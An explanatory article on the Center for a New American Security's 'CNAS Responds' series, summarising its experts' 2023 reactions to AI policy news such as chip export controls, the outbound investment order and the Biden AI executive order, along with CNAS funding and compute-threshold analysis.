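# CNAS Responds: the Center for a New American Security's rapid expert reactions to AI policy news

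## What CNAS Responds is and how an installment is made

CNAS Responds is a series of web pages from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Each page collects short signed statements from CNAS experts about one piece of news. CNAS was using the label by May 2023. The subjects include summits and elections, but at least five installments from 2023 concern artificial intelligence (AI) or the chips that run it. They cover a Senate hearing, a Pentagon op-ed, an order on investment in China, new chip export controls and President Biden's executive order on AI.

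CNAS opened in 2007 and works on national security and defence policy. CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* names Michèle Flournoy as a co-founder, and she later served as chief executive. CNAS's pitch to corporate donors describes it as led by both Democrats and Republicans, and lists seven research programs: defence; technology and national security; energy, economics and security; the Indo-Pacific; the Middle East; transatlantic security; and the military, veterans and society. The technology program does most of the AI work, with some help from the defence program. In November 2026 CNAS launched an AI Policy Lab, which it called a major expansion of more than a decade's work on the subject.

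CNAS "does not take institutional positions on policy issues", and its publications reflect only their authors' views. So it is a mistake to write that CNAS backed an executive order or opposed a chip rule. An individual expert, such as Paul Scharre or Emily Kilcrease, may have done so, and a colleague in the same installment may have disagreed.

### The parts of an installment

The page on President Biden's AI order is a good example. CNAS (2023) published it on 30 October, the day the White House released the order. It opens with two sentences, one describing what has happened and one announcing that CNAS experts respond. The page then gives readers permission to use all quotes with attribution, and provides the name and email address of a press officer who arranges interviews.

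Eight statements follow, each under its author's name and job title, with no text joining them. Scharre, the executive vice president and director of studies, wrote one paragraph, while Sam Howell, a research associate, wrote five on the shortage of American scientists and engineers. Five of the eight authors worked in the technology program, one in the defence program and one on a CNAS project about AI safety; Scharre's job covered the whole center.

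The short author boxes at the foot of the page can mislead because CNAS updates them, so an old page shows jobs that people took later. Hannah Kelley signed her October 2023 statement as a research associate, but her box describes her as a policy adviser to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Tim Fist signed as a fellow, but his box lists him as a senior adjunct fellow. The title printed above a statement is therefore the one to cite.

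An author's listed title can omit another job. On 9 August CNAS (2023) gathered eight reactions to the outbound investment order, which restricts US investment in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies. Three of the eight authors were adjuncts, people attached to CNAS who may have their main job elsewhere. One of them, Thomas Krueger, signed only as an adjunct senior fellow, but he was also a senior policy adviser on international trade at the law firm Akin, which then publicised his contribution.

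### What the design is for

The permission line and the press contact suggest that the intended user is a journalist on a deadline. So does the placement of the installments, two of which CNAS's *Press* listed in January 2024 among notices of its experts' appearances in the news. A reporter can quote a sentence with attribution without waiting for anyone to call back, and can phone for more.

It is hard to measure how often reporters do this. *Commerce Strengthens Oct 7 Semiconductor Rules*, an article in the trade newsletter WTTL, quotes Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS on the October 2023 chip rules: "The U.S. can slow, but not stop, China's advancements". Chilukuri made that argument in the installment on those rules, and in both places he called for more domestic chip production and immigration reform. But the quoted sentence is not in his statement for the installment. The newsletter may have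 condensed his words or taken them from another source.

Because nobody has to agree on a text, the pages can come out fast, and the disagreements stay in. The June 2023 installment is a small example. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had written an op-ed presenting the Pentagon as a careful user of military AI and inviting China to match it. CNAS (2023) published three reactions the following week:

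- Josh Wallin wanted the Pentagon to go further and share technical information with China on testing AI systems. Meetings between American and Chinese engineers, he argued, would not harm US competitiveness.
- Bill Drexel agreed that nuclear command was a sensible place to start building confidence, but saw little sign that China wanted to cooperate. It had not yet promised to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons.
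- Michael Depp thought the challenge to China would not yield much and was not really meant to. In his reading, Hicks was reassuring countries that already worked with the United States.

A newspaper could quote any one of them as "a CNAS expert" and leave its readers with a different impression each time.

The differences were milder a month earlier, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he supported licences for AI developers, independent audits and clearer liability. CNAS (2023) published four reactions the next day. Drexel found the openness to regulation among senators and industry remarkable. Wallin asked what would decide whether a company needs a licence, and who is liable once outsiders have modified an openly released model. Depp expected the talks to turn "much more acrimonious" when they reached specifics. He feared a repeat of cybersecurity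 and social media, where everyone agreed there was a threat but not what it was, and legislation stalled. Caleb Withers, the most prescriptive of the four, saw agreement forming on a new regulator but not on a blanket pause in scaling up AI. He wrote that anyone who distrusted Altman should "call his bluff" and regulate the most advanced models, which would then have burdened only a handful of rich labs.

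A quick reaction to a long legal document may rest on a partial or preliminary reading. Fist judged the Biden AI order from "the text released so far". When CNAS (2023) collected reactions to the updated export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain chips and chipmaking tools abroad, Krueger offered his points as "an initial reading" and Scharre began by remarking how much there was to digest. A news story that quotes only one line of a statement will usually leave out such caveats.

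### Subjects and timing

The series also covers subjects other than technology. An April 2024 installment (CNAS, 2024) previewed President Biden's meeting with the Japanese prime minister, Kishida Fumio. Its three contributors all came from the Indo-Pacific program. Lisa Curtis reported speculation that the two countries would link their military command structures more closely, and that Japan might join part of AUKUS, the defence technology pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Jacob Stokes expected concrete results on Japan's own forces, the alliance and Japan's other partnerships. The installment on Taiwan's January 2024 election also came out before the event it covered.

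The most unusual occasion was the release of the film *Oppenheimer* in July 2023, which CNAS (2023) marked with fifteen statements on nuclear security. Contributors included three interns, an executive assistant and a serving naval officer. Some of the statements also discussed AI. Depp argued that nuclear arms control is a poor model for controlling AI, because few countries had access to nuclear technology when the controls took shape and the consequences of a mistake were clear, whereas AI is easier to produce and spread and its risks are less well understood. Drexel compared AI engineers who favour international solutions to the physicists of the 1940s, whose similar hopes ran into the politics of the Cold War.

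| Date of installment | Occasion | Timing | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2023 | Altman's Senate testimony | Next day | 4 |
| 21 June 2023 | Hicks's op-ed on military AI | Following week | 3 |
| 21 July 2023 | Release of *Oppenheimer* | Day of US release | 15 |
| 9 August 2023 | Outbound investment order | Same day | 8 |
| 17 October 2023 | Updated chip export controls | Same day | 7 |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden AI order | Same day | 8 |
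| 8 April 2024 | Biden–Kishida meeting | Before the event | 3 |

Same-day publication, then, is the habit for executive orders and regulations, where reporters need comment within hours. For the rest the timing is looser.

### Older and neighbouring formats

CNAS was writing for reporters in this way well before it used the label "CNAS Responds". In 2016 CNAS's *Press* listed a "CNAS Press Note" on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, which Scharre wrote jointly with Kelley Sayler. CNAS's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* instead collected separate signed comments, with ten single-paragraph comments from seven experts, and closed with an offer of interviews. CNAS published it on 13 February 2019, two days after President Trump signed an order launching the American AI Initiative and in the same week that the Defense Department released a summary of its AI strategy.

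Most of the seven welcomed both documents but worried about what would come next. Scharre said the defence strategy could not be carried out without enough funding, and that taking the money for AI research from other sciences would harm American competitiveness. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, said the White House and Congress had yet to combine a set of separate actions into a national plan.

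Two other CNAS formats are similar, and later reactions to AI policy often appear in them. One, *Noteworthy*, reprints excerpts from an official document and places experts' signed comments directly below the passages they concern. The July edition of CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) covered the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House; Scharre called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules. CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) on the Biden AI order came out three days after the CNAS Responds page on the same order.

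Those three days, and the need to attach each remark to a clause, allow closer reading. Fist, for instance, found a loophole in a reporting rule for cloud companies that would have been hard to spot from a summary on the afternoon of the announcement. The rule applied only if a foreign customer's model passed one size threshold *and* the data center passed another, so a customer could escape it by training an equally powerful model for longer on a smaller cluster.

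CNAS Insights, the newest of the three formats, consists of short signed analyses of current events, usually by one or two authors. It was not among CNAS's publication types in April 2024, but by September 2026 CNAS listed it beside reports, commentary and congressional testimony. An Insights piece is an ordinary article that develops an argument more fully than CNAS Responds does, but without the range of opinions. In November 2026, for example, Richard Fontaine wrote one that set out ten national security tasks for the incoming Congress.

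### Who pays for CNAS

AI companies, chipmakers and arms manufacturers all fund CNAS, by its own account. CNAS publishes its donors in bands. The list for the year from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024, which takes in the installments on chip controls and on the Biden AI order, includes these:

| Amount | AI, software and cloud companies | Chip industry | Defence companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 and above | Amazon, Microsoft | | Northrop Grumman |
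| $250,000 to $499,999 | Google | | |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | Amazon Web Services, Meta | Nvidia, Qualcomm, Semiconductor Industry Association | Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | Palantir | Intel | Anduril, BAE Systems |
| $25,000 to $49,999 | Apple, Scale AI | Korea Semiconductor Industry Association | General Dynamics, L3Harris |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. The top band also includes the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The list doesn't show what the money was for, but Open Philanthropy describes one of its grants to CNAS as $5,149,398 over three years for work on AI policy and governance.

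CNAS's policy is to accept contributions on the written condition that it keeps its intellectual independence and full control over any content the money supports. It names its donors every year and generally refuses anonymous gifts, though it makes exceptions for some individuals. It says it does no lobbying.

Full reports include this information. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report on managing AI risks, Egan, Michaels and Withers thank the charity Founders Pledge for its support and print the independence statement. The AI installments of CNAS Responds have neither, so a reporter who takes a quotation about chip controls from one will not learn there that Nvidia is a donor. Nvidia's donations do not seem to have determined the experts' views on chip controls, since most of the CNAS experts who commented in October 2023 favoured tighter limits on what Nvidia could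 sell to China. It is harder to tell whether donors influence which subjects get staff and attention, and the statements are not enough to settle that.

CNAS also briefs its corporate donors on breaking policy issues through an online series called Close Calls. Donors pay $35,000, $65,000 or at least $125,000 a year, and all three levels include the series. Depending on the level, they may also request two, four or six private briefings with CNAS experts.

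Outside critics have criticized CNAS's foreign funding more than its corporate funding. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accused CNAS of repeatedly violating its own ethics policy, according to the encyclopedia article *Center for a New American Security*. The group cites Taiwan, which gave between $100,000 and $249,999 in the years before a 2020 CNAS report urged Washington to strengthen ties with it. Taiwan stood to gain from that advice, but the example doesn't show that the donation changed it. Taiwan's representative office in Washington was still giving an amount in the same range in 2023–24.

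## August to October 2023: investment and chip controls on China

Two of the 2023 installments dealt with attempts to slow China's AI industry: an August measure to keep American investors out of it and an October measure to keep advanced chips from reaching it. Most of the CNAS experts supported both, but they differed on how much either could achieve. Tim Fist identified a weakness in each, and later events tested both points.

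### The outbound investment order

The order of 9 August required the Treasury Department to ban some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and to make investors report others. Treasury published a draft of its plans the same day and asked for comments. None of the eight experts whose statements CNAS collected opposed the order.

Emily Kilcrease, who directs the energy, economics and security program, thought the administration had largely managed "a pitch straight down the middle" between China hawks, who wanted a broader break, and industry, which wanted fewer obstacles. She liked the order's narrow scope because the agencies could enforce it, and because allies would find a plan grounded in national security easier to copy than a protectionist one. But she wrote that the order did not set out a clear view of which kinds of AI mattered for security, and that the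 draft probably left out many of the most exciting and potentially risky advances.

She also expected economists to object that China can get plenty of capital elsewhere, and replied that this risked "confusing macro data with micro problems". Fist argued that withholding American money would not hurt China much, because it was reportedly preparing a $143 billion package for its chip industry, against $53 billion in the US CHIPS and Science Act. He said China instead lacked know-how, which in chipmaking and AI only a handful of firms possess. Private equity investors often bring expertise along with their money, and Fist thought the restrictions would be most useful in stopping this transfer. He called it "likely a solid bet", but gave no figures on how often investors pass on anything valuable.

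Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, made a similar case two days later at an event CNAS held with the Atlantic Council, another think tank. Jin writes in *Event Summary* that Harrell argued that early-stage American investors help young companies reach the market and grow, and that China could not easily replace them even if it kept its other sources of capital.

Fist objected to the draft's treatment of AI. Treasury was considering banning investment in companies whose AI software was designed exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and requiring investors only to report investments in AI for cybersecurity, robotics and smaller-scale surveillance. The rules would not cover a general-purpose model sold to businesses, because it is not designed exclusively for any of these uses. Fist noted that such models already showed potential for cyberattacks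 and for designing biological or chemical weapons.

The other statements dealt less with AI:

- Jacob Stokes gave the most wholehearted support. Americans should at a minimum not fund or advise work that could give China a technological advantage, he argued, and diplomacy would have to carry on while both sides competed.
- Sam Howell worried about quantum computing, which could be years or decades from practical use. The order might help Washington see what competitors were doing, but it might also stifle a young American industry just as it began to grow.
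- Thomas Krueger noticed that the order would prohibit quantum investments at a time when the United States had no meaningful export controls on quantum technology.
- Hannah Kelley wondered when biotechnology would join the list.
- John Hughes expected the scope to change as the government learned what worked.
- Travis Mosier thought Chinese retaliation would be limited, but that Beijing might extend its export restrictions beyond gallium and germanium to other materials for making chips.

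Mosier was nearly right, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists rare earth magnets along with those two metals among the exports China has restricted in response to American chip controls.

### How Treasury's final rule treated AI models

Treasury's final rule is dated 28 October 2024, more than a year after the executive order, and took effect on 2 January 2025, according to the department's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)*. The rule kept the split between banned and reportable investments. It also followed the reasoning about know-how. The government-technology news site MeriTalk quotes Treasury as focusing on investments that bring "intangible benefits" as well as capital.

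For AI, Treasury added a test based on how much computation a company used to train its model. The National Law Review gives the thresholds:

| Computation used in training | Consequence for a US investor |
|---|---|
| More than 10^23 operations | Must notify Treasury |
| More than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
| More than 10^25 operations | May not invest |

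This largely met Fist's objection, because a size test applies to a general-purpose model regardless of its intended use. The lower threshold for biological models also dealt with one of the dangers he had named.

The computing threshold for the ban was high, though. Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, according to *The H20 Problem* from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank for which Fist was writing by 2025. That is 35 times the notification threshold but only about a third of the ban threshold. On the computing test alone, an American fund could have invested in the developer of a model that size as long as it notified Treasury.

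### The chip rules of October 2022

The October installment was about changes to export controls issued on 7 October 2022 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces such controls. The original rules were meant to restrict China's ability to obtain or manufacture advanced chips and to build supercomputers, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). CNAS hosted Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, to discuss them later in October 2022. CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) is the transcript.

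A chip needed a licence only if it had both a computing score of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for moving data on and off the chip, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The second threshold mattered because companies train large models on many linked chips.

A chip that failed either test was exempt from the controls, so Nvidia made two chips for China with slower links, the A800 and H800. They were nearly the same as its restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service. The H800 was on sale for almost seven months before Washington stopped the sales. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months.

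### What the experts made of the 2023 update

BIS released its revised chip controls on 17 October 2023. The new rules replaced the link-speed test, extended the licence requirement to more countries through which chips might reach China, and covered shipments to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

Paul Scharre called a US lead in advanced chips "absolutely essential", because the most powerful AI systems depend on them. He warned that pushing too hard might lead foreign companies to remove American parts from their products to escape the rules. He expected the controls to remain "a moving target" as the technology changed.

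Vivek Chilukuri also wanted the United States to stay ahead, but thought that controls could only slow China. In the installment CNAS published that day, he pointed out that Washington had failed to stop even a poor and isolated North Korea from building a nuclear weapon. The comparison is loose, because a country can deter its enemies with a few warheads, whereas a competitive AI industry needs very large numbers of chips. Controls may therefore do a lot of good even if China learns to make some.

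Kilcrease welcomed "stronger alignment with key international partners". A year earlier the controls had looked risky, partly because the United States was acting alone. Krueger thought it "safe to assume" that the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking tools, had agreed to the new rule. The only evidence he gave was the administration's general habit of consulting allies.

Kilcrease identified cloud computing as the main gap. The update could stop a Chinese cloud company from buying restricted chips for a data center abroad, as Fist pointed out, but it did not prevent a customer in China from renting time on such chips from somebody else. BIS asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules, including customer identity checks. Del Sozzo and colleagues still describe offshore rental as open to Chinese users who are not under sanctions.

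Krueger noted that officials would apply a presumption of approval to export licenses for countries not under an arms embargo, but would still have to ask about cloud customers, government users and each buyer's plans. He feared that they would attach conditions that exporters could not meet or that nobody could enforce. He also doubted that the rules would restrict many chips, because a new exemption let companies export some of them for consumer uses.

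The exemption also covered a weaker class of data center chips, although a heading in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes it as being for consumer-grade chips. To send those data center chips to China, a company had to notify the Bureau and wait 25 days to see whether it objected.

Bill Drexel welcomed the tighter limits on chipmaking tools but expected Chinese companies to look for ways around them. Four months later, CNAS experts sent BIS a joint submission, *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024). They estimated that if enforcement did not change, smugglers could be getting thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China by 2025. A cutting-edge general-purpose model needed about that many, but a specialised model, such as one that predicts protein sequences, needed only tens or hundreds,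 which makes its development much harder to prevent. The submission proposed a register of chips and random inspections.

Howell gave the most attention to the drawbacks of the controls. She wrote that they could hinder innovation, put American companies at a disadvantage and cut them off from foreign talent. She expected similar controls on quantum computing and biotechnology to follow.

### Fist's loophole in numbers

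Fist's main technical point was about performance density, the measure that replaced link speed. BIS began to look at a chip's computing power per unit of silicon area to stop Chinese buyers from getting around the limit by combining many smaller chips that would not individually need a licence.

The calculation has two steps. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. (A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.) If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For data center chips, BIS set these limits:

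| Treatment | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification can replace a licence | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Notification can replace a licence | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Fist thought the method reasonable but saw a way around it. The formula used the area of all the logic on the chip, including parts that do nothing for AI, so a designer could lower the density by adding silicon.

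Take a hypothetical data center chip that performs 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance is 125 × 16 = 2,000. Suppose the designer makes it larger without making it any faster:

| Area | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mm² | 6.67 | Licence required |
| 340 mm² | 5.88 | Notification |
| 500 mm² | 4.00 | Notification |
| 630 mm² | 3.17 | Outside these controls |

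This workaround is possible in theory, but the chip would have to more than double in size, which is expensive because larger chips are more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. The designer can't enlarge the chip with cheap, older silicon, because BIS counts only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors.

Padding doesn't help a chip that scores 4,800 or more. At 2,400 the density limit drops to 1.6, so a chip with that score would need more than 1,500 mm² of silicon to get under it, while 750 mm² is enough for a chip just below 2,400. A company that wanted to sell the fastest possible chip to China without a licence would therefore make a very large one that scores slightly under 2,400.

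### How Nvidia built the H20

Nvidia did almost exactly that. On 9 November 2023, just over three weeks after the announcement, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the company already had samples of three new chips for China. They had previously believed that the new rules closed every loophole.

The H20 was the most powerful of the three. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its performance density as 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. These two figures imply a chip area of roughly 800 mm².

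Nvidia made the H20 by reducing the performance of the large piece of silicon it already used for the H100, rather than by adding silicon. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that only 78 of the H20's 144 clusters of computing cores are active, a figure taken from a benchmark result because Nvidia never published one. Nvidia cut AI computing performance even more. Comparisons by Del Sozzo and colleagues imply that the H20 has about 15% of the computing score of the H200, which uses the same silicon.

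Fist had therefore identified the right weakness, but he described a designer who increases a chip's area while keeping its speed. Nvidia kept the area and reduced the speed, which also lowers the density and needs no new design. The H20's idle silicon probably mattered too. Nearly half of its core clusters are switched off, and its density would have exceeded 3.2 if BIS had excluded just a tenth of the chip's area from the calculation.

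The 2023 rule reduced the computing power Chinese buyers could get far more than the 2022 rule had, when Nvidia could comply by slowing the links between chips. But it also dropped the test of link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 connections of up to 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's rate.

Neither Fist's statement nor the new limits addressed memory. The H20 has a lot of fast memory, which helps most with running a finished model rather than training one. According to IFP, it performs about 20% better than the restricted H100 at that task. This mattered more as developers began running models to generate training data and improve the models' reasoning. Washington made its decisions on H20 and H200 sales to China in 2025.

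### An objection from industry

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on the 2022 rules, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that they were too broad. The constituent said that foreign companies, including Chinese ones, would replace any American companies that had to leave the market. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that the United States imposes alone, and would keep them as narrow as it could.

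CNAS experts conceded part of this in their statements. Scharre named the same risk, and Kilcrease accepted that the controls make it harder for the United States to compete globally, but thought security justified them. Her answer was partly to cooperate with allies, which leaves fewer foreign suppliers free to step in. Chilukuri went further, arguing that if China is determined to make its own advanced chips whatever Washington does, selling it American ones will not remove the competitor, and the United States should put at least as much effort into its own industry. He wanted public support for chip research and design, which he thought the CHIPS and Science Act had largely neglected.

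So far Chinese suppliers have not filled the gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. They are less confident about the long run. Britain once banned exports of textile machinery, but its rivals in America and continental Europe still acquired the technology.

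## October 2023: the Biden executive order on AI

Thirteen days after announcing the new chip controls, the Biden administration issued Executive Order 14110, which addressed the safety of AI built in the United States. The order gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 specific tasks, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). It covered subjects from civil rights to visas, and only a small part of it placed duties on the developers of the most powerful models. The CNAS experts differed most over what that part would achieve.

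### What developers had to report

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The requirement applied to "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that perform very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

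Developers had to tell the government about any such model they were training or planning to train, and explain how they protected the training process and the model's weights. They also had to describe their safety measures and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

It is hard to know how dangerous a model will be before anyone has trained it, so the order used size as a stand-in until Commerce worked out its own conditions:

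| What the company has | Size at which it had to report |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data center, with fast internal links | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second |

An operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. At full speed, a cluster just large enough to require reporting would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or a little under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity. Fist assumed 30% and estimated that the same number of operations would take about 40 days on roughly 50,000 of the best chips then available.

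Scharre reported in the comments CNAS published on 2 November that officials said they had chosen the threshold to cover future systems but no existing ones. He cited leaked information that training OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

### How the eight experts read the order

None of the eight statements CNAS published on 30 October opposed the order. Five used the word "step", from Wallin's "first step" to Chilukuri's "biggest step yet".

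Scharre, the most confident about the order's effects, expected the reporting duty and new testing standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to "ensure that the most powerful AI systems are rigorously tested" before their release. Fist wrote that companies would have to share the results of any safety testing they planned to do, but he could not tell whether the government would be able to block an unsafe model. He still thought the measures would push companies in a safer direction. He wrote that anyone who wanted "more toothy regulation" would probably have to wait for Congress, because an executive order cannot create regulatory powers that the Constitution or Congress has not granted.

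The order's wording supports Fist. Until NIST had written its guidance, a company had to report the results of any red-team testing it had conducted for a list of dangers, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The reporting section also did not set a safety standard that a model had to meet.

Chilukuri saw the order largely as a message to other countries, timed for a British summit on AI safety that week. He considered it part of a democratic alternative to China's use of AI for mass surveillance and social control, and singled out its support for privacy-preserving technology and its standards for the government's own use of AI. Drexel also saw a rivalry with China, but he put more weight on practical help abroad. He thought the United States would have to compete in helping other countries build AI industries, because China was already running AI training projects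 through the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure program. Depp wrote that it was "not enough to just continually claim a leadership role" and that the administration would soon need proposals that other governments had agreed to.

Wallin asked which institutions could do that work. He thought rigorous standards from existing bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, could help AI systems from different countries work together. He left open whether governments would also need a new agency, which some people had compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor and restrict very large models. Depp had argued in July that nuclear arms control was a poor model for AI. A debate between the two could have been useful, but the format didn't let them respond to each other.

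Kelley was especially pleased that the order gave so much attention to AI's benefits, and she thought this would help win support abroad. Scharre wrote only about safety. Like Depp, Kelley wanted to see what happened in practice.

The eight statements left out some major subjects. None mentioned the chip controls, the companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download, or who would pay for the agencies' new work. They also didn't mention that the next president could cancel the order, though a presidential election was a year away.

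### Howell's talent figures

Howell read the order as a response to a shortage of people trained in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). She wrote that the United States would be short of nearly 2 million STEM workers by 2025 and that international enrolment at American universities had fallen steadily since 2016. She added that 60 percent of the foreign AI PhD graduates who left the country said visa problems had strongly influenced their decision.

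Part of the argument comes from *Technology Competition* (2023), a CNAS report she wrote that July. It attributes her quotation about talent as "the most important driver of progress" to a 2019 interim report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It also gives data for her claim that American students "consistently underperform" on standardized tests. In the 2018 round of an international test of 15-year-olds, the United States came 18th of 77 in science and 37th in mathematics. Eighteenth is in the top quarter, so "underperform" fits the science result only in comparison with the leaders, including China. Her point about degrees is stronger, since fewer than 40% of students who start out intending to major in a STEM field finish with a STEM degree.

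The 60 percent figure probably comes from *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), which surveyed recent graduates of top-ranking American AI doctoral programs. It is a share of those who left, so it does not show how many graduates the country was losing. Howell names no source for the shortfall of nearly 2 million, the largest number in the statement. Her July report has narrower projections. Its section on the chip industry, for example, includes a projected gap of 300,000 engineers and nearly 90,000 technicians by 2030.

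The order could do only a little about this. It told departments to speed up visa processing and to consider letting more people renew their visas without leaving the country. Howell wanted Congress to go further, and in the Noteworthy edition she suggested raising the cap for STEM experts on H-1B visas, the main type for skilled workers.

### What the full text added

The Noteworthy edition that CNAS published on 2 November added a ninth contributor, Caleb Withers, to the original eight. Scharre's comments changed the most. His first statement had made the order sound stronger, but he now wrote that it did not address what would happen if the government judged a company's safety measures inadequate, and that companies did not need approval before releasing a model. Fist had suspected something close to this three days earlier.

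Scharre also argued that publishing model weights was "effectively negating" the chip controls, because Chinese laboratories don't need advanced chips to train a model if they can download one. He favoured using export controls to stop companies from publishing the weights of the most advanced dual-use models, though he acknowledged that the idea was contentious and that open models save start-ups and academics tens of millions of dollars in training costs. "Negating" is too strong, because a company still needs chips to run a downloaded model for many customers or to train a better one. His point about misuse is harder to answer, because a user with the weights can often train away a model's safeguards. He put the cost at a few hundred dollars.

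Withers agreed that safeguards are easy to remove, but he did not call for restrictions. He hoped the order's public consultation on open weights would show which disagreements mattered enough for the government to step in.

On biology, Fist defended the much lower threshold for specialised models because someone could take an AI system built to find medicines and "run it in reverse". Drexel wrote that only about four fifths of the companies that make DNA to order had some way of screening for dangerous requests, which left loopholes for anyone trying to make a weapon. The order called for a screening framework and directed agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that follow it. Drexel thought this would encourage more companies to screen, but noted that biosecurity experts also wanted wider adoption abroad.

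Wallin noted that the order barely covered military and intelligence uses of AI and left them to a later National Security Memorandum. He did not question the need for a memorandum or the Pentagon's earlier work, but he could not yet tell whether the memorandum would change much.

### Money, legal authority and the revocation

Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told The Cipher Brief in November 2023 that he gave the order an A for speed and effort, a B for content and a C for execution. He said many of its tasks came without funding, and many of the agencies that were supposed to regulate AI had little or no authority to do so.

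Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies was less concerned in the same article. He reported that many agencies believed they already had the powers they needed, and the one big gap he saw that only Congress could fill was high-skilled visa quotas. The two views are partly compatible, since an agency may have plenty of authority over AI in its own industry even if no agency has authority over cloud computing or frontier models in general.

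A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued that presidents had previously used the Defense Production Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that the order exceeded the law's scope by using it to regulate AI. If that is right, the reporting duty Scharre valued most was legally vulnerable.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda that Trump cancelled at once. He also told two of his policy advisers to review what agencies had already done under them, and he soon began issuing his own AI orders.

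Fist's caveat concerned how much an executive order can do, and he did not discuss how long one lasts. A law would have been both stronger and harder to undo, so the revocation gave a second reason for his view that serious regulation needed Congress. Chilukuri came closest to discussing permanence when he wrote in the Noteworthy edition that the effect of the president's backing would "inevitably fade with time". He hoped the new White House AI Council would keep officials' attention on the subject, but the same order had created the council, so it could not protect the policy from a president who wanted to drop it.

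### The threshold three years later

In the same edition, Chilukuri warned that rules built around specific technical thresholds risk becoming outdated. Scharre answered that the order directed Commerce to update the threshold as needed. He expected models to reach the threshold, since the computation used to train large models had been doubling roughly every 10 months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 23 months, so counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest models would have reached 10^26 operations in early 2025 and about 4.5 × 10^26 by December 2026.

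Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. So if the leaked figure for GPT-4 was right, most of these models took less than five times as much computation as GPT-4, even though some were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

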